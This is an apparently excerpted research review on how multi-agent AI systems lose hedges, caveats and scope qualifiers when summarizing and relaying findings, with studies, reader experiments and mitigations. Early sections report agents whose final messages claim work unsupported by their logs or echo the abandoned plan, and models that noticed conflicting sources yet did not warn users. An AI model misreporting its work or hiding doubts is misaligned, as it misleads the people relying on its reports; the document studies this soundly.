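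It isn't clear how common these claims are. When Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand, they found support in the log for 36. They had sampled across a language model's different verdicts, so the 99 don't represent all claims. The model found support for 66 of the same 99 and agreed with the hand check only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.19). Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich report the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims but draw no conclusion from it.

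The messages also tended to resemble the agent's original plan when the agent had departed from it. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich subtracted each message's similarity to the log from its similarity to the plan. The difference rose with the distance between plan and log (a rank correlation of 0.55), and accounting for the lengths of the message, plan and log barely changed this. A programmer might therefore learn least about a change of course when the change was large. But the comparison can't show that a particular message misdescribed the work, because it used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and most messages had few claims to compare.

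### Doubt that an orchestrator does not pass on

Monitoring an orchestrator's confidence can fail to catch weak answers from a sub-agent. In *Lost in Communication*, researchers applied four standard measures of uncertainty to a sub-agent and to the orchestrator that relayed its reply. They used three open-weight models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating quantities and using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the sub-agent's, even when the relayed content was fixed.

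Suppose a sub-agent reports that a bridge is 340 metres long but would have given a different figure on each attempt. The orchestrator only has to copy "340 metres", which it can do with near-total confidence. Because that confidence is only about the copying, measuring it would not show that the sub-agent had guessed.

The finding is about these measures of uncertainty, not the wording of the messages. If the sub-agent had written "roughly 340 metres, but I am not sure", an orchestrator could copy the whole sentence just as confidently, and the correlation would still be weak even though the reader had received the warning. So the study is good evidence against relying on the orchestrator's confidence, but it is not evidence that orchestrators delete hedges.

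In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) tested what orchestrators do when a sub-agent is wrong. They asked 14 models to summarize three documents at a time from a set of 30 research papers and 15 nineteenth-century novels. For each document, the model could call a sub-agent and receive a five-sentence summary without the original text. The researchers had altered some of these summaries, in one case to include the false claim that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention.

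When the researchers replaced a summary's main point with a false claim, the models repeated the false claim in 40.1% of cases on average. The lowest rate (22.5%) and the highest (61.4%) were both for models from Google's Gemma family. When the researchers added a false claim and left the true ones in place, the average was 27.3%.

The remaining cases were not necessarily successes, because a model that condenses three summaries into one answer has to cut something and may have cut the false claim without noticing it was false. In a second test, the models answered questions about a long document using a sub-agent's reading report. The answer depended on the altered claim, so the models were less likely to drop it merely by condensing. They adopted it 94.7% of the time.

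Whether a false claim came from a sub-agent or the user seemed to make little difference to how often the models repeated it. When Yang and colleagues gave six of the models the same altered summaries as information from the user, the models repeated the false claims 36.7% of the time, compared with 39.0% when a sub-agent supplied the summaries. The models also repeated false claims more often for papers published after their training data ended, probably because that data contained nothing to compare with the summary.

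In tests with web searches and a tool for running code, where the researchers also altered the results, some models detected a problem but did not mention it to the user. When Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted a false search result, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user. Across all the models, 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content from a search or a calculation carried a warning. Muse Glimmer supplied most of those warnings, and without it the rate was 1.5%.

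The 4.2% does not include the sub-agent tests, so it doesn't measure how often an orchestrator warns that a sub-agent's report looks unreliable. That rate could be lower, because an orchestrator without the original document is less likely to spot a conflict. It could also be higher, because models may treat another agent's summary more critically than the output of a calculation.

Yang and colleagues also planted errors rather than caveats. An orchestrator that repeats a false claim has failed to raise a doubt of its own, whereas the orchestrator in the Drug A example dropped a doubt that the sub-agent had written down. The search tests come closer to the Drug A case, and they show that a written doubt can reach an agent and have little effect. Six models adopted false results 75.4% of the time without a label, and 70.3% of the time when each result was labeled as low in reliability and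 the models were told to consider such labels.

An agent can also change a doubt while storing it for later. Many agents keep a written memory that they revise as new information arrives, so each revision passes information from the agent to its own later steps. *Memory Is a Derivation* (2026) followed stored memories through repeated rewriting. The rewriting increasingly changed the recorded time of an event, or its status as planned, uncertain or completed. In one case, a woman's plan to found an academy became a statement that she "is actively building" it.

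Later steps relied heavily on the memory's contents. Replacing a correct memory with a distorted one raised the failure rate on later tasks by 84 to 93 percentage points for the three models tested. Removing the memory, on questions that needed it, raised failures by 93 to 99.5 points. A plan recorded as a fact was therefore almost as harmful as no record, and probably harder to notice, since an agent with no record could report the gap.

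### A team that adds hedges

Agents do not always remove doubt from each other's work. In *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams*, Agachan, van Duijn and Zohrehvand (2026) had teams of five agents (a researcher, an analyst, a writer, a critic and a manager) write a business report on each of 43 gaming laptops, using product listings and customer reviews. In one version of the team, the manager could send work back for revision, normally up to twice, while in the other it could only comment. Both versions covered every laptop, with the same models in the same roles.

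The reports by teams whose manager could order revisions had 53% more hedges, such as "may" and "could" (5.03 per 1,000 words, compared with 3.30). The reports averaged about 1,040 words, so the absolute difference was small, at fewer than two hedges per report.

The revisions seem to have caused the increase in hedges. The writer's first draft had about as many hedges as the other team's report. Second drafts had 1.95 more per 1,000 words than first drafts, though the typical revision kept about 88% of the earlier text. The writer mostly softened its claims and added material without reconsidering the analysis. GPT-6 Astra also added doubts when Liao and colleagues asked it to prepare paragraphs for peer review, so the prospect of criticism may make some models more cautious.

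The extra hedges did not make the reports more accurate, but accuracy had almost no room to improve. Agachan and colleagues checked facts from the product listing, such as the memory, processor and price, and 85 of the 86 reports restated all of them correctly. Writers have no reason to hedge such facts. Hedges would have mattered in the conclusions about customers' opinions, but the study did not check whether those conclusions were true.

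Some of the added caution may have been justified. A laptop needed only five customer reviews to be included in the comparison, too few to support a firm statement about what buyers think. Agachan and colleagues acknowledge that their list of hedge words can't distinguish a well-placed "may" from an evasive one. They interpret the hedges as harmful because a panel of five language models gave the revised team's reports lower scores for clarity and usefulness. The gap in usefulness was small (4.62 against 4.72 out of 5), and two human raters who compared 20 pairs of reports had no clear preference.

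A count of hedges would also not reveal the problem with Drug A. If the orchestrator had ordered a revision, the sub-agent might have written that the drug "could possibly help to reduce" attacks. The digest would contain more hedges, but the pharmacist would still not know about the unopened trial.

### What readers notice

A person at the end of the process sees only the final text and must judge from it how far to trust the findings. Ghafouri and Ferrara tested this with texts from their 100-pass chains, recruiting about 200 people for each type of text. Some read the original, and others read a version that the model had relayed 100 times and then rewritten for a human reader.

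Readers of the original article about library renovations answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Most readers of the relayed version knew how much money the city would invest (78%) and what share of residents supported the plan (88%), but almost none knew how many jobs it would create (2%) or which councilman had voted against it (1%). The relayed version no longer contained the information needed to answer the last two questions, including the name of the plan's main critic.

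The readers sensed that something was missing. When asked whether the article gave them enough information, they rated the relayed version 2.86 out of 7 and the original 3.49. Their support for the renovation hardly differed between the two versions.

Lost uncertainty seems harder to notice. In another experiment, each participant read either the original or the relayed versions of two texts about artificial sweeteners, one heavily hedged and one very assertive. The table shows average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

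| Rating | Hedged, original | Hedged, relayed | Assertive, original | Assertive, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Convincing | 3.28 | 4.32 | 3.62 | 4.15 |
| Appropriately confident | 3.72 | 4.74 | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Would use sweeteners | 2.93 | 2.53 | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The hedged text had become firmer during the chain without new evidence, yet readers thought its level of confidence was more appropriate than before. They never saw the original, so they could not tell that the text had become firmer.

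The loss of hedges can't fully explain the higher ratings, because the assertive text had become less certain and its credibility rose even more. Both originals were deliberately extreme, so readers may have preferred ordinary prose. A hedged text by a competent scientist might gain much less credibility from being relayed, or even lose some.

The relayed texts also did not make people more willing to use sweeteners. Willingness fell slightly for the hedged text, but the difference was not statistically significant. People may find a text more credible without changing what they would do, at least when the decision is hypothetical and about something as familiar as sweeteners.

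Missing viewpoints were easier to spot than missing hedges. A reader who knows that a subject is controversial can expect to see both sides, but has no similar way to tell that "reduces" was once "may reduce". Readers rated an original text on data privacy at 5.90 out of 7 for presenting several perspectives fairly, and the relayed version at 4.85. For a text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker, the same rating fell from 6.46 to 4.46. People who read the relayed version of that text were also less confident in their own position, though on average they supported the speaker about as much as readers of the original did.

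An ordinary team of agents might rewrite a finding three or four times, not 100. The readers saw only the end points of the chains, so the experiments don't show how people would respond to a shorter chain.

Readers may also misjudge how much a summary affects them. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, tested Amazon's AI summaries of customer reviews in an experiment with 278 people. Both the summaries and the reviews changed people's opinions of a product, and negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones. Participants said they preferred the reviews, but often underestimated the influence of the summaries. If a company asks its managers how much they rely on AI digests, they may therefore answer honestly but underestimate it.

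Misinformation from an AI system can also change what people remember. PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* describes an experiment in which people read an article and later answered 15 questions, ten about its main points and five about false details. Those who discussed the article with a misleading chatbot had the most false memories of any group and the fewest accurate ones. The false statements were deliberate, which is a stronger intervention than dropping a hedge. Someone who reads "Drug A reduces migraine attacks" may later remember the evidence as stronger than it was, but this experiment did not test that.

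These experiments also don't show what people do with a caveat that reaches them. The pharmacist in the example read "adults under 65" and ordered the drug for everyone. To measure how often this happens, researchers would have to give people the same digest with and without a caveat, ask them for a decision that the caveat ought to change, and compare the decisions.

### Qualification attrition

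Hill (2026), in *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments*, offers a theory of "qualification attrition" that covers every step from the first analysis to a person's approval of the decision. The term means the loss or weakening of assumptions, uncertainty, dissent and other conditions that matter to the decision, as people and AI systems turn one document into the next.

In Hill's example, an analysis finds with moderate confidence that Option A is best as long as demand stays above a certain level and a particular supplier remains available. The executive is told only that the analysis identifies Option A as optimal. Hill argues that this can happen even when every contributor summarizes reasonably well.

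He calls the result a formation–authorisation gap, the difference between the grounds an executive would need to justify the decision and those the executive can see, understand and question. The gap doesn't depend on how much text survives, since a long report can bury important conditions that a one-page summary could keep. It also doesn't depend on whether anyone understands how the AI system works. An executive may be well informed about the limits of an opaque system, or poorly informed about those of a transparent one if a later step left them out.

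Hill's concept of attrition is close to uncertainty absorption but narrower, because it covers only losses that bear on whether the decision is justified. This makes it more useful for checking a system of agents, because the orchestrator could drop most of a sub-agent's report without causing any attrition. It also makes attrition harder to measure, since someone has to decide which qualifiers matter before counting those that survive.

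The claim that every contributor can be competent is debatable. If an analyst knows that an executive will read only the summary, leaving out the condition about the supplier looks like a mistake. The claim is more convincing for agents that don't know who will read their output or why. For example, a sub-agent told to "find trials of Drug A" can't tell that the pharmacist treats patients over 65.

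Hill's theory has no data behind it yet, and he presents its main claims as propositions for others to test. The most important is that a larger gap increases the risk of acting on inadequate grounds, even when the quality of the analysis and people's trust in each source stay the same. This nearly follows from his definitions, because an executive who lacks the necessary grounds is already at risk of acting on inadequate ones. A useful test would need a separate measure of the outcome, such as whether the executive would have chosen differently after reading the original analysis.

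None of the studies described here followed individual caveats through a deployed system with several layers of agents and a person at the end. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used records of real work, but they counted actions in a single final message. Ghafouri and Ferrara's texts reached human readers, but only after 100 identical passes in an experiment. Agachan and colleagues saved every draft by a team of agents, but they counted hedge words without checking which claims those words qualified.

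A company that already records the messages between its agents could do such a study. Researchers would mark the caveats in each sub-agent's report, check whether each one appears in the orchestrator's digest, and ask the person who acted on the digest whether the missing ones would have changed the decision. This would cover only the doubts that agents wrote down. To find unwritten ones, the researchers would have to run the sub-agents several times on the same task and look for answers that differ between runs.

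## Ways to keep qualifiers in a summary, and how well they work

A user can ask a model to keep the author's hedges, a developer can change how the model picks its words, and software can check the finished summary against its source. In systems of several agents, developers can also change the form of the agents' reports to each other. Researchers have measured how some of these steps affect hedges, but for others they have measured only related outcomes, such as whether an agent finishes its task.

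### Asking for accuracy

Telling models to be accurate made their summaries worse in Peters and Chin-Yee's tests. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times as high with the prompt that warned against inaccuracies as with the plain prompt (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The step-by-step prompt made no significant difference overall. The table shows how many summaries of the 100 medical abstracts had a generalized conclusion with each prompt.

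| Model | Plain | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |

Across the six models, the accuracy prompt raised the total from 315 summaries to 386. It backfired on most of them, though Claude improved. DeepSeek accounts for 41 of the 71 extra summaries, so the size of the overall effect depends heavily on that model.

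Peters and Chin-Yee compare the result to "ironic rebound", in which people who try not to think of something think of it more, but they did not test this explanation. The prompt also didn't mention hedges or limits, which might explain why it didn't help, but not why it made the summaries worse.

Belem and colleagues found no such harm from a similar instruction, which told newer models not to add unsupported content. The instruction reduced both increases and decreases in certainty about equally. The two studies measured different things, since Peters and Chin-Yee's totals largely reflect changes of tense.

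### Asking for the qualifiers themselves

Specifying what to keep in the prompt has worked better. Belem and colleagues added three instructions, one at a time, to their prompts for scientific findings: keep the meaning, don't add unsupported content, and don't change the certainty of the original. With all three, the average distortion rate fell from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news.

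These figures show the combined effect of all three instructions. The two general ones lowered the share of paraphrases that became more certain only from 26.7% to 24.6%, and adding the certainty instruction lowered it to 19.4%. At that point, 20.7% of the paraphrases had become less certain, so errors in the two directions were almost equally common.

Even if a summarizer overstates certainty as often as it understates it, someone who reads only one summary can still be misled. A prompt could even balance the two kinds of error by adding more errors. Under the original prompt, 23.9% of paraphrases became less certain. Weakening another 2.8% would have balanced the errors exactly but raised the distortion rate to 53.4%.

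The rule against copying phrases from the source still applied, so a prompt that let the models copy "may" could improve on the remaining 40%.

Du and colleagues tested a similar prompt on clinical documents, instructing models to use only the source, add no diagnoses, and keep hedged statements hedged. The table shows percentages with the plain prompt and then with this one. The last two columns again cover only the claims that the output retained.

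| Task and model | Claim retained | Uncertainty level retained | Rewritten as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician summary, Claude | 55 → 68 | 43 → 63 | 42 → 25 |
| Clinician summary, Gemini | 50 → 62 | 46 → 63 | 38 → 24 |
| Clinician summary, gpt-oss | 53 → 59 | 44 → 56 | 38 → 29 |
| Patient version, Claude | 33 → 37 | 34 → 43 | 45 → 40 |
| Patient version, Gemini | 47 → 48 | 39 → 46 | 43 → 37 |
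| Patient version, gpt-oss | 48 → 51 | 38 → 48 | 43 → 34 |

The share of claims that kept their level rose by 7 to 19 percentage points, with larger gains in the clinician summaries. Because the models also kept more claims, the share of all source claims that appeared in Claude's clinician summaries at their original level rose from 24% to 42%. Even in the best case, more than a third of the retained claims did not keep their level.

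This approach adds a few sentences to the prompt and probably makes the summary longer, since the models kept more claims. Over-hedging stayed below 2%, but the benchmark can't detect a "may" added to a firm diagnosis. That is a risk with some models, since GPT-6 Astra included redundant doubts in the peer-review experiment.

Better prompts also have limits outside medicine. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate summaries without telling them which came from five recent models and which from human writers. The raters judged the human summaries more faithful. The human summaries kept that lead even when the researchers wrote more specific prompts, changed the temperature or asked a model to correct its own work. The ratings measured faithfulness in general, so they don't show how much of the gap comes from dropped qualifiers.

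Peters and Chin-Yee also propose, but did not test, a hidden instruction telling a chatbot to report results in the past tense. The instruction would almost certainly improve scores on their measure, but lay readers seem to pay little attention to tense.

### Temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability and picks one. Temperature, written $T$, changes those probabilities before the pick:

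$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

A temperature of $T = 1$ leaves the model's token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most likely token, and at $T = 0$ (greedy decoding) the model always picks it.

Suppose a model has written "Drug A" and the next word will be either "may" or "reduces". The table shows how often it writes "may", depending on which word has the slightly higher probability.

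| Temperature | "may" starts at 45% | "may" starts at 55% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.7 | 43% | 57% |
| 0.2 | 27% | 73% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

A low temperature therefore makes a model more consistent, but it preserves a hedge only if the hedged wording is already the model's favourite.

Two studies disagree about whether a lower temperature helps. Peters and Chin-Yee recommend a temperature of 0 for important work, because the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower at 0 than at 0.7. (If half the summaries at 0.7 had such a conclusion, about 19% would at 0.) In Belem and colleagues' tests, greedy decoding, which is equivalent to a temperature of 0, increased distortion, and most of the added changes increased certainty. Perhaps the older models' most likely summary stayed close to the abstract's tense and limits, while the newer models' most likely paraphrase used a firmer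 verb.

The results may differ for other reasons. Peters and Chin-Yee measured scope and Belem and colleagues measured certainty, so a low temperature could improve one and worsen the other. One study used whole abstracts and the other used single sentences. Running the same models on the same abstracts at several temperatures, and scoring both scope and certainty, would settle much of this.

Research on a related problem also found no single temperature that is best in every case. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested many combinations of model, document length and hardware on questions about documents. A temperature above 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 40% of them. The choice of model usually mattered more than the temperature.

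Changing the temperature is free, but many chat websites don't offer the setting. Developers who can change it should test the effect on their own model and documents.

### Removing unsupported entries

A developer can also check the output without changing the prompt or settings. Min and Chen (2026) did this for compaction in *Prune the Summary, Not the History*. They studied OpenClaw, an agent system whose summaries list decisions, open tasks, rules, pending requests and exact identifiers such as file names.

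These summaries mix facts with the summarizer's own plans. In one task, a user asked the agent to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary omitted that scope qualifier and recorded only that the agent should send the movie list, so the agent sent every title, including those the friend had not asked for. Min and Chen analysed 35 failed runs. In 29 of them, the agent failed because it acted on a specific summary entry, and earlier results supported only four of those entries.

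Their method, source-judged compaction, works as follows:

1. The usual summarizer writes a new summary from the previous one and the history since then.
2. The software splits the summary into entries and searches the results of the agent's actions for passages related to each entry.
3. A judging model receives the entries, the passages and the previous summary. For each entry, it gives the probability that the entry contains information from an action's result or from the previous summary.
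4. The software deletes entries that score below 0.5 and leaves the others unchanged.
5. The agent continues from the shortened summary, which also becomes the previous summary at the next compaction.

Min and Chen ran every task three times. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agent solved in all three runs.

| Tasks and model | Ordinary summary | Source-judged summary | Full history |
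|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated apps, GPT-5.6 Luna | 64.3 | 73.2 | 78.6 |
| Simulated apps, MiniMax-M3 | 55.4 | 62.5 | 73.8 |
| Office work, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68.4 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| Office work, MiniMax-M3 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 72.6 |

The gains ranged from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The judge cost less than $2 per 1,000 tasks, and the agents used slightly fewer tokens because their summaries were shorter. Using a separate model as the judge seems to matter, because when the summarizer's own model did the judging, results were worse than with ordinary summaries in three of the four settings.

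The method is promising for agents, but it doesn't test for lost hedges. "Drug A reduces migraine attacks" contains information from the trial report, so it would probably pass even if the report said "may reduce". The software also can't restore a missing word, because it only deletes entries.

It can even remove a qualifier, as in one task where it deleted a note that limited a text message to newly registered recipients. GPT-5.6 Luna recovered the limit from the user's instruction, but MiniMax-M3 did not and failed two of three runs. Entries with a supporting source were also only slightly more likely to be correct than entries without one (92.2% versus 90.6%).

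### Checklists

A checklist can ask about hedges directly, as some of the thirty questions in Sheth and colleagues' method do.

The method was tested on news summaries in eight languages. When Qwen3-235B judged the summaries, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faithful and on unfaithful summaries) was 74.9% with the checklist and 70.1% without it. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b was the judge, the average gain from the checklist was only about 0.3 points.

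The best version sends the judge a separate request for each of the five groups of questions. A developer could save most of the extra cost by putting all the questions in one request, which lowered balanced accuracy by about one point.

These figures cover every kind of unfaithful summary. Sheth and colleagues did not report how well the hedge questions work by themselves. A developer who cares about hedges could compare the scores for those questions with human judgments, then use those scores instead of the final verdict.

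### When the checker sees only the previous summary

A checker can detect a dropped qualifier only if the text it compares with the summary still contains that qualifier. If the first summary of a paper changes "may reduce" to "reduces" and the second repeats "reduces", a checker that compares the two summaries finds no change.

In the notation for certainty used earlier, let $x_0$ be the paper and $x_1$ and $x_2$ the two summaries. The total change is

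$$c(x_2) - c(x_0) = [c(x_1) - c(x_0)] + [c(x_2) - c(x_1)]$$

A checker without access to the paper can measure only the second bracket. It can also miss a gradual change. If certainty rises from 0.40 to 0.55 and then to 0.70, a checker that ignores changes below 0.20 will pass both steps, even though the total rise is 0.30.

Source-judged compaction has a version of this weakness because the previous summary counts as a source. It deleted 30% to 40% of entries at the first compaction but only 9% to 18% at later ones, partly because entries that had passed once were now in the previous summary. An error that passes the first check therefore tends to pass the next. Keeping the original documents for the checker avoids this but requires more storage and longer inputs.

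### Report formats with some test results

Using named fields in a hand-off makes some losses easy to count, but it does not always prevent them. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), an orchestrator had to tell sub-agents which data fields a program must accept and return. These details were already in a strict format, so software could check whether each field name appeared in the code. The orchestrator still failed to pass on required details in at least 29 of 292 builds (9.9%). On one kind of task, compliance review, those builds averaged 0.18, compared with 0.44 for the others.

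*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested something closer to the loss of a qualifier, namely whether a fixed restriction, such as a stop on some work, still applied after a hand-off. When a model shortened the hand-off but kept its structure, the restriction kept its force in 72.2% of 72 runs and lost it in the rest. The next agent never took a forbidden action in these runs, but the result shows that a hand-off can keep a field while weakening its content.

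Keeping recent material word for word may make agents less likely to answer too soon. In *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents difficult research questions and shortened their history after every twelve rounds. The table shows how often the agents answered before running out of steps, and the average score (out of 100) of those early answers.

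| What the agent kept | Answered early | Score of early answers |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 63.7% | 37.4 |
| Summary and last six rounds | 30.8% | 63.3 |
| Last six rounds only | 30.9% | 61.0 |
| Neither | 29.3% | 56.0 |

If the score is the percentage of correct answers, about 40% of summary-only runs ended in an early wrong answer, compared with 11% when the agent also kept six rounds of history. Missing history can't fully explain the difference, since agents that kept nothing were no hastier than those that kept six rounds. Perhaps the summaries made incomplete findings look finished, but Wan and colleagues did not report which doubts the summaries omitted. The overall scores were almost the same, at 27.7 and 28.1.

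Agents can also attach a signal of uncertainty to their results. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (2026) describes debate systems in which agents send each other confidence values, or state their remaining doubts before a final judgment. Shi and colleagues propose remedying confidence laundering by sending information from the model's internal states, because the next agent can't tell from a single number whether to search again, ask the user or try another tool.

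A signal made the tested models less overconfident, but a warning on every message could have the same effect, so a fair test would also check whether the models still trusted reliable answers. In addition, people can't read internal states, and the receiving model has to be able to use them. Written warnings avoid both problems, but the labels on unreliable search results described earlier had little effect on what agents adopted.

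### Formats that still need a test

A sub-agent could report on Drug A in separate fields instead of prose.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim, with its hedge | Drug A may reduce migraine attacks. |
| Applies to | Adults under 65 |
| Caveats, word for word | The trial enrolled only 40 people. |
| Evidence | Link to the passage in the trial report |
| Agent's own doubts | I found a second trial but could not open it. |

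The last field matters because a single "confidence" field would mix the agent's doubts about its search with the trial author's doubts about the drug. The agent should also write "none found" when it looks for caveats and finds none, because an empty field could mean it never looked.

An orchestrator could copy the caveats into its digest without rewriting them. Copying worked well for names and numbers in Zeng's chains of work briefs, but there seems to be no comparable test with caveats. Copying every caveat from many reports could also make the digest too long to read, so someone would still have to decide which ones matter.

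Links to the original let a reader recover a lost qualifier. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) describes a related design for people who take over a task from a colleague. The design combines the system's records with the colleague's report and keeps the origin of each item, so the reader can see which account it came from. A link helps only if the reader opens it, and some research agents cite pages they have not opened.

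Researchers could adapt an existing experiment to compare these formats. Liu describes a study by KC and Budathoki that interrupted coding agents and had successors continue from the code alone, the full log, free-form notes or structured notes. The adapted version could plant a caveat in the first agent's work and test which format leads the successor to act on it.

### A worked audit

An organization can measure the loss in its own system without waiting for such studies. Suppose two sub-agents summarize twelve drug trials and an orchestrator turns their reports into a digest for a hospital pharmacist. The orchestrator never sees the trial reports. An auditor takes these steps:

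1. Match each claim in the digest with a passage in a trial report.
2. Mark every hedge, scope qualifier and caveat that limits those claims in the trial reports.
3. Look for each one in the sub-agent's report and then in the digest, accepting new wording if it is equally strong.
4. Mark any qualifier in the digest that has no counterpart in the trials.
5. Ask the pharmacist which of the missing qualifiers would have changed an order.

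The invented results are as follows.

| Qualifier | Trial reports | Sub-agents' reports | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges | 30 | 24 | 21 |
| Scope qualifiers | 20 | 14 | 7 |
| Caveats | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 60 | 44 | 30 |

The share that survives both layers is

$$\frac{44}{60} \times \frac{30}{44} = \frac{30}{60} = 50\%$$

If the auditor had compared the digest only with the sub-agents' reports, the survival rate would have appeared to be 68%, and the auditor would have missed the 16 qualifiers lost in the first layer.

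The total also hides large differences between types of qualifier. The digest kept 70% of the hedges but only 35% of the scope qualifiers and 20% of the caveats. If it also contained nine hedges that the trials don't support, a simple count would find 30 hedges in both the trials and the digest, and the nine lost hedges would go unnoticed.

The pharmacist decides that six of the 30 missing qualifiers would have changed an order, and four of those six disappeared in the first layer. Checking the digest against the sub-agents' reports could restore only the other two. Giving the checker the trial reports could restore all six, so that is the better change here, even though it means processing more text.

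With only 60 qualifiers, the 50% is a rough estimate. If qualifiers were kept or dropped independently of each other, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 37% to 63%, so the auditor would need more digests to tell whether a new prompt had made a modest improvement. A second person should also mark part of the sample, because people often disagree about whether two phrases are equally certain. The audit starts from claims in the digest, so finding tentative results that the agents left out would take a separate search of the trial reports.
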